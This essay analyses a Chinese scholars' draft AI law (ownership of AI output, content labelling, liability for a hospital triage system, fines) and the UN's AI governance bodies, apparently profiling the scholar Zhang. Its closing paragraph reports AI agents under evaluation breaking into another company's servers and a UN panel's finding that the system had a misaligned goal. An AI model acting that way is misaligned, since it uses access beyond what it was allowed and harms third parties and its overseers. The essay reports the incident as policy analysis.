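Article 36 would protect AI-generated content as a copyrighted work or a patentable invention if the content meets the ordinary legal conditions, with protection depending on how much the user contributed. Only a person or a legal entity could hold the rights. The user would have to disclose that AI mainly produced the content, and would own it unless the contract with the provider gave it to someone else. This default is weak because a provider can claim ownership in its standard terms.

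The rule in Article 36 is close to what courts were already doing. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) describes a 2023 case in which the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The user had written tens of lines of prompts and adjusted the result several times, and the court treated him as the author. In an earlier case, filed in 2018, the same court had denied protection to an article that software generated automatically. Article 36 would mostly save later courts from working out the principle again, though it does not specify how much prompting is enough for copyright.

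Article 48 requires providers to put an invisible identifier in AI content and to make it traceable. They must add a visible label where the public might be confused, and nobody may remove either one. A year later, on 7 March 2025, four Chinese government bodies issued more detailed labelling rules and a mandatory technical standard, both of which took effect on 1 September. The deep-synthesis provisions of 2022 already required labels, so it would be wrong to credit the draft with the 2025 rules.

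The 2025 rules spread labelling duties across far more parties than Article 48 does. AGORA's text of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) requires a platform to check an uploaded file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. The platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, that it may be if only the uploader declares it, and that it is suspected to be if the platform only detects traces of AI. App stores must check labelling materials, and users must declare what they post. However, a user who accepts responsibility for labelling can ask the provider for content without a visible label, and the provider then keeps logs for at least six months. Article 48 has no such opt-out, so in this one respect the scholars' draft was stricter than the government's rules.

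In *Leading international practices in labeling AI-generated content*, Zhang praises the new rules for following content from production through distribution to use. She explains that visible labels show which content is synthetic, while hidden ones show who generated it and who spread it. In Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, she says the drafters paid considerable attention to what platforms should do when someone uploads content without the required label.

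One of Zhang's examples is a fraud in Hong Kong in which criminals used a fake video conference to steal up to HK$200 million. Criminals will not label their fakes, and in this case no platform was checking an upload. Labels probably work better against careless sharing than against fraud. Geopolitechs also quotes an anonymous lawyer who doubts that watermarks and metadata resist tampering and that platforms have reliable tools for detecting synthetic content. Even a correct label tells viewers only that a machine made a picture, not whether the picture is misleading. Zhang expects the system to move eventually from a formal check to an assessment of "sufficient reliability", but she doesn't explain how.

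The labelling rules also support the case for narrow rule-making. According to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, they go further on paper, in several ways, than the EU's transparency duties or American companies' voluntary commitments. China introduced them through ministry rules and a technical standard, without an AI law.

### When the hospital system harms a patient

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with chest pain. An AI system ranks him as low priority, a nurse follows the ranking, and he suffers permanent heart damage while he waits.

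For ordinary AI, Article 85 makes the provider liable if it failed to meet its duties under the law and its product caused the damage. The patient would have to show the failure, for instance that the provider never did its risk assessment, which would be difficult because the provider keeps the assessment report.

The hospital system is critical AI, so the burden of proof reverses and the provider is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault. It would have to produce its assessments, test results and records of earlier errors, and explain why they did not reveal the problem. This may be the strongest protection in the draft, and it gives companies a reason to do the yearly assessment properly. The patient still has to prove that the system caused his injury, and the provider may answer that his heart would have suffered the same damage even with prompt treatment. If another law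 caps compensation, the cap applies unless the developer or provider acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

It is unclear whether the reversal depends on an official notice that the system is critical. Article 85 refers simply to critical AI, which Article 50 defines by its effects, so a court could probably apply Article 85 to a system that no department had yet classified. That reading would be sensible, because a patient's chances in court should not depend on how quickly officials classify a system.

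The hospital is the user, and Article 86 makes it liable if it was at fault, for example if the nurse ignored obvious signs of a heart attack. The rule that medical AI is only "a reference" helps the provider, which can argue that a clinician was supposed to decide. The hospital can reply that it bought the system because its staff could not assess everyone quickly. Article 86 also makes a developer or provider liable for its own failures, so the patient may have claims against it as well as the hospital. Where other laws assign liability differently, they prevail.

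If a product defect caused the harm, Article 88 lets the patient claim from the producer and the seller. A hospital or provider that has already compensated him can recover the money from them. If the provider is also the producer and seller, the patient can choose between the AI law and ordinary product liability. But the draft doesn't define "product", so a vendor that runs the ranking as an online service might argue that it didn't sell one.

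Article 89 allows punitive damages only if the company knew of a significant safety risk and failed to act, and the circumstances are serious. For example, a patient harmed by a hospital's AI system would have a good case if two other hospitals had already reported that the system underrated chest pain in younger men and the vendor had left it running. The draft sets no multiple or maximum for the award.

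Article 91 lets the patient claim directly from an insurer if the provider or hospital has a policy. If a court awards him 2 million yuan and the policy covers 1.5 million, whoever is liable pays the other 500,000. But the draft only encourages companies to buy insurance, so a patient harmed by a small, uninsured vendor might win in court and still collect little. Zhao Jingwu, another co-author, told Global Times that policy incentives would draw insurers into the market. Compulsory cover for critical AI would have protected patients better, although insurers may not yet have enough data to price it.

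### Infringing users and foundation models

Article 87 deals with users who infringe others' rights. If someone uses an image generator to copy an illustrator's characters, the illustrator can notify the provider, giving her real identity and initial evidence. The provider must promptly forward the notice, warn the user, and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. If the provider is slow, it shares liability for the additional harm. If it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing, it is jointly liable with the user.

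Cheng defends this "safe harbour" in the symposium, arguing that service providers have little control over what users do, so placing all the liability on them would discourage innovation. The procedure suits a generator less well than a website that stores an infringing file. The website can delete the file, but the generator's next user can produce the same character with different words. Article 87 also gives the accused user no way to contest the notice.

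Under Article 90, whoever develops, provides or uses a product built on a foundation model is liable for it. The foundation model's provider is jointly liable only if it knew or should have known that they were using its model illegally and failed to act. Providers of open-source models are exempt even from this joint liability. The exemption makes sense where the publisher has lost control of the model, which is Han Xuzhi's argument for leaving free open-source AI out of the law altogether. It is much harder to justify when a publisher keeps selling technical support to a customer it knows is running a fraud.

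Article 90 may also leave a gap in the hospital case. If the vendor built its system on another company's model and the error came from that model, nobody was using the model illegally in the ordinary sense. The patient would probably have to rely on Article 88 and show that the model was a defective product.

### Fines and room for error

Under Article 82, the oversight department first orders a violator to correct the problem, issues a warning and confiscates any illegal income. It fines the company, up to 1 million yuan, only if the company refuses to comply. The people directly responsible face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

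In serious cases, a department at provincial level or above can impose a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The draft does not specify whether the higher or lower figure applies, or whether the department may choose. For a firm with a turnover of 4 billion yuan, the maximum could be 200 million yuan or 50 million. If the lower figure applied, the maximum fine would be a smaller share of turnover for larger companies once turnover passed 1 billion yuan. Article 83 directs departments to consider a company's size and turnover, which suggests that the drafters wanted large companies to pay more, but legislators should settle the point by adding "whichever is higher". The department can also suspend the business, revoke its licence, fine responsible individuals up to 1 million yuan and bar them from senior posts for a time.

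Article 93 allows the department to reduce or waive these penalties for developers, providers and users if they have effectively implemented a risk compliance system, cooperate with the investigation, correct the problem and accept punishment. A second paragraph allows lighter criminal penalties, or none, but only for developers and providers, who must also admit guilt.

Zhang's summary in the symposium is broader than the article and makes the draft seem more lenient than it is. She writes that developers, providers and users who comply can be exempted from both administrative and criminal liability. This extends the criminal part to users and omits the requirement to cooperate and admit guilt. The summary fits her general argument that the law should give companies "room for error" (容错空间) to innovate while China catches up.

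Together, these provisions may be a weak deterrent. A company that skips its risk assessment but completes it when ordered may pay no fine, and if its service is free, it may have no illegal income to lose. After a serious violation, a large firm with a good legal department can present its compliance system and ask for a waiver, but small firms are less likely to have such a system.

Supporters can reply that Article 93 requires a system that works in practice, and that the department may refuse leniency. Rewarding cooperation also has a benefit, because a company that expects the maximum fine whatever it does has a strong reason to hide an accident. Cheng favours combining control during development with lenient treatment afterwards for companies that comply. Article 93 does not affect compensation, so the hospital's patient could still claim in full from a provider whose fine the department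 had waived.

These replies justify reducing a penalty better than cancelling it. A company that reports a fault quickly and fixes it should be penalized less than one that conceals it, but it can still face some penalty. The drafters could have kept full waivers for violations that hurt nobody and allowed only reductions where someone died or was seriously injured.

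## Her views on global AI governance and her work at the UN

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI to analyse how countries could govern AI together and make recommendations. Zhang joined it and described its work a few weeks later in the Global Times article *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023). The article is probably the fullest public account of her views on international governance. Global Times is a state newspaper and paraphrases most of her answers, so some of the emphasis may be the paper's rather than hers.

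The body had 39 members, 20 of them women, from 33 countries. TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill*, a profile of the UN's technology envoy, notes that they came from governments, companies and universities, and names Mira Murati of OpenAI alongside Zhang. The other Chinese member was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (2023), Will Henshall expected the group to have little power itself but thought it might shape a future UN agency.

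The UN advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations: a scientific panel on AI, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not propose an international agency with powers of enforcement. The report reflects a majority consensus, and no member was expected to endorse every point, so it doesn't show which ideas Zhang proposed or opposed. Members served in a personal capacity, but Global Times reports that Zhang felt honoured to represent China.

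### What the UN carried out

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in one resolution on 26 August 2025. Guterres launched the Dialogue a month later, according to Fudan University's *United Nations Launches Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). The other recommendations have made less visible progress. On funding, for instance, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, lists Guterres's report to the Assembly on voluntary financing options among the UN's efforts, but that report is still far short of a fund.

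The panel has 40 experts and first met on 3 March 2026. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July and covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the panel's main difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He says governments need assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need to be free of political influence to be credible.

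The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in 2027. It does not negotiate rules. Oweke (2026) explains in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that summaries of the sessions will feed into consultations between governments, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue. The review should take place between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could use it to begin work on a binding agreement, or decide that the panel and the Dialogue are ineffective and end both.

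### Her positions

Zhang argues for a UN role in governing AI on the grounds that AI's risks cross borders whether or not countries cooperate, and that countries have neither common rules nor an organisation to coordinate them. She told Global Times in 2023 that it was too early to say what kind of regulator countries could build, but that mechanisms under the UN were the most likely to produce consensus. At a seminar in June 2024, quoted by TIME, she went further and said the UN should be "the most important international organization in global AI governance". TIME also reports that she has called for regulation of military AI and for every country, whatever its size, to have a say in global standards. It doesn't report what military rules she wants, so her position on military AI is hard to assess.

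She made a more modest proposal for the leading AI powers, arguing that China, the United States and Europe have different industries and rules and so should cooperate where they already agree. Her examples came from the American executive order of October 2023, which, like Chinese rules, called for watermarks on AI-generated content and assessments before release. She also welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, which China had just signed in Britain with some 28 other countries and regions. She credited it with proposing an international supervision mechanism, which is a generous reading because the declaration left regulation to each country.

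The common ground was also narrower than her examples suggest. Chinese assessments of generative AI largely covered content, while the American order focused especially on models that might help someone build weapons or attack computer networks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Still, starting with shared practices is sensible when a treaty is out of reach. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argued at Concordia AI's July 2024 forum in Shanghai that American and Chinese experts should compare best practices first, and leaders should look for an agreement later.

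Zhang's most distinctive argument is that a model's risks differ with the language of its users, so a Chinese system needs filters for slang, sarcasm and ambiguity that an English one would miss. She told Global Times that models such as ChatGPT and Claude operate in English and translate when users write in another language, which can distort the meaning, and that the danger is greater for languages less similar to English. Her explanation is too simple, since these models learn from text in many languages and don't run a separate translation step. But her practical conclusion is better supported, because a developer that tests its model only in English has little evidence about how it will answer an insult or a request for medical advice in Lao. This is also a good reason to give small countries a say in standards, since they know which failures to test for.

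Zhang conceded in 2023 that American export controls on advanced chips might slow China for a while, because the United States dominated the chips' design, manufacture and sale. She predicted that in the end the controls would only make China speed up its own research. That incentive is real, but the controls could still work, since a country can spend more on chips and still have fewer good ones than if it could buy them. Judging the policy would require an estimate of how far China would have got without it, which she doesn't offer.

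### Cooperation and countermeasures in the draft

The international chapter of the scholars' draft contains both her hopes for cooperation and her objection to such controls. Article 78 would commit China to helping write international rules and standards, seeking frameworks with broad consensus, and fulfilling its responsibility as a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Article 80 provides for foreign aid to narrow the gaps among developing countries in AI and in the capacity to govern it. Article 81 covers police and judicial cooperation, including against terrorists and organised criminals who use AI. None of the chapter's four articles mentions military AI.

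Under Article 79, China may take corresponding countermeasures if a country or region adopts "discriminatory" prohibitions or restrictions against Chinese citizens or organisations in developing, providing or using AI. China's Data Security Law of 2021 has a very similar clause. The drafters don't define "discriminatory", name the body that would decide, or limit the response to AI. If a government barred a Chinese company from renting computing power for training, China could bar that country's firms from Chinese data centres, or perhaps restrict an unrelated export, depending on how officials read "corresponding".

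A right to retaliate can be compatible with cooperation, and trade agreements often contain one. But those agreements usually also provide for someone to hear the dispute, while under Article 79 China would judge its own complaint. Article 2 also extends the law to activities outside mainland China that may affect its national security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations there. A foreign developer could face duties under a law its own government had no part in making. This is hard to reconcile with giving every country a say, though the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies as well.

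These clauses matter for the purpose Zhang gave the law at the Shanghai forum in July 2024, when she said it should be a "calling card" that explains China's model of AI governance to the rest of the world. A single statute would serve that purpose better than a collection of ministry rules, which few foreign officials will read. A minister in a developing country might well find the provisions on aid and public computing power attractive, while an American or European reader would probably turn to Article 79 first. China still had no such law in April 2026, so Zhang was by then offering its existing rules as a "reference point for global governance" instead.

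### The case against relying on the UN

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted in Geneva in July 2026 that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, thought binding global rules essentially unachievable in the present political climate. These doubts don't refute Zhang's claim that the UN is likelier than anyone else to produce consensus, since that can be true even if the UN is unlikely to succeed. But they mean that her argument supports the UN much more as a place to talk than as a regulator.

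Zhang chaired a panel on international governance in Shanghai in July 2024. *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation called there for globally binding UN agreements. It does not record any opinion from Zhang on the idea.

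The UN is also slow. Its first proposal for an advisory body on AI dates from 2020, and governments did not meet for the Dialogue until 2026. A model can go through several generations in that time. The panel has been quicker. In September it published a brief on an incident from the same summer, but it can only advise.

The UN also has little power over the companies that build the models. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in Geneva, has 40-odd members, including executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is represented. The commission's task is to widen access and build trust. It cannot make rules, so companies may have gained a hearing at the UN without accepting any obligations. Several academics and campaigners complained that the commission had no place for civil society.

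Oweke answers such objections by appealing to legitimacy. Many developing countries feel that richer ones wrote the international rules on tax and debt without them, and they want to take part this time before the rules are settled. If the UN fails, he expects exclusive clubs and incompatible national laws to take over. The summits that began at Bletchley have not done obviously better, since he finds that their pledges have had uneven and unclear effects. Oweke's argument is the strongest support for Zhang's position, stronger than the prediction of consensus she relies on, because it would hold even if agreement took a very long time.

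The UN may be able to do most on technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted what it bills as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models. Watermarking and assessment before release, Zhang's two examples of common ground, both depend on this sort of agreement about methods. Her wish for every country to have a say is harder to satisfy here, because a small country may be entitled to a seat but have no engineer to send. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, where her co-author Cheng Ying works, leads the new push on evaluation, and Stokel-Walker describes Chinese institutions as far better organised in these meetings than Western ones.

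### China's own organisation

China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, days after the Geneva session, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation committed to the purposes of the UN Charter, and that Guterres attended the ceremony. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists the signatories as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. The list omits at most one signatory, so the United States and nearly all of Europe did not sign.

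By November the organisation had 38 founding members. China was the first to approve the agreement, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. The organisation plans to focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in poorer countries.

Zhang seems to have said nothing publicly about the Shanghai organisation. Her co-member Zeng Yi argued in CGTN's *Expert* (2025) that no single platform can solve every problem, but that only the UN can join their efforts together. This would give such bodies a place in a UN system, and it works if the Shanghai organisation trains officials and shares computing power. If it starts to write standards, its members may arrive at the UN with a common position, and countries outside it would have good reason to distrust the result. By Zhang's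 own test it is a poor substitute for the UN, because although 38 governments can agree more easily than 193, their consensus would not include the United States, whose companies build the strongest models.

### Official positions and frontier risk

On most of these issues, Zhang's views are close to her government's. Sun Xiaobo (2026), the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, set out the ministry's position in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*. He called the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance, asked for a greater voice for developing countries, and said China supports models built on other countries' own languages. Zhang praised the government's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2024 she emphasised its commitment to the official goal of a "community of shared future for humankind". Her support for the UN is also common among Chinese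 academics. Three prominent scholars all back a UN-centred framework in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. Zhang may agree with the policy, but she also has reasons not to express disagreement publicly, because she advises ministries and publishes in state newspapers.

Zhang was franker than officials tend to be about why China worried less about advanced AI. Global Times asked her about a remark in TIME that such concerns were voiced less often in China than in the West. She replied that China was still a "follower" in the industry, which made the Western concern easier to understand. She added that China did take security seriously, and cited its rules on data, algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. Those rules barely address the risk of people losing control of a very capable system. Her first answer is more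 convincing, although according to the same article, some Chinese scientists had already joined Western colleagues in calling for mandatory registration and auditing of advanced AI.

If China's being behind explains the silence, concern should grow as the country catches up, and it has grown among officials. Sun said in August 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, and noted reports that some models can attack critical infrastructure. Zhang appears to have published nothing in her own name on loss of control since 2025, and her April 2026 article does not mention it. Zeng and colleagues include a section on preventing major global risks and list her as a contributor, but the list includes people who only sent comments.

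In that article she prefers rules that address observable risks, which conflicts with the UN panel's main warning. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's concern that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Waiting for evidence is defensible for chatbots that foster emotional dependence, since a regulator can still step in after the first users are harmed, but it is a much worse policy for accidents that can't be reversed.

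Events have since narrowed the disagreement. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that a real system had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control. But a breach of another company's servers is a concrete, observable risk, so by Zhang's criterion regulators now have grounds to write rules for it.
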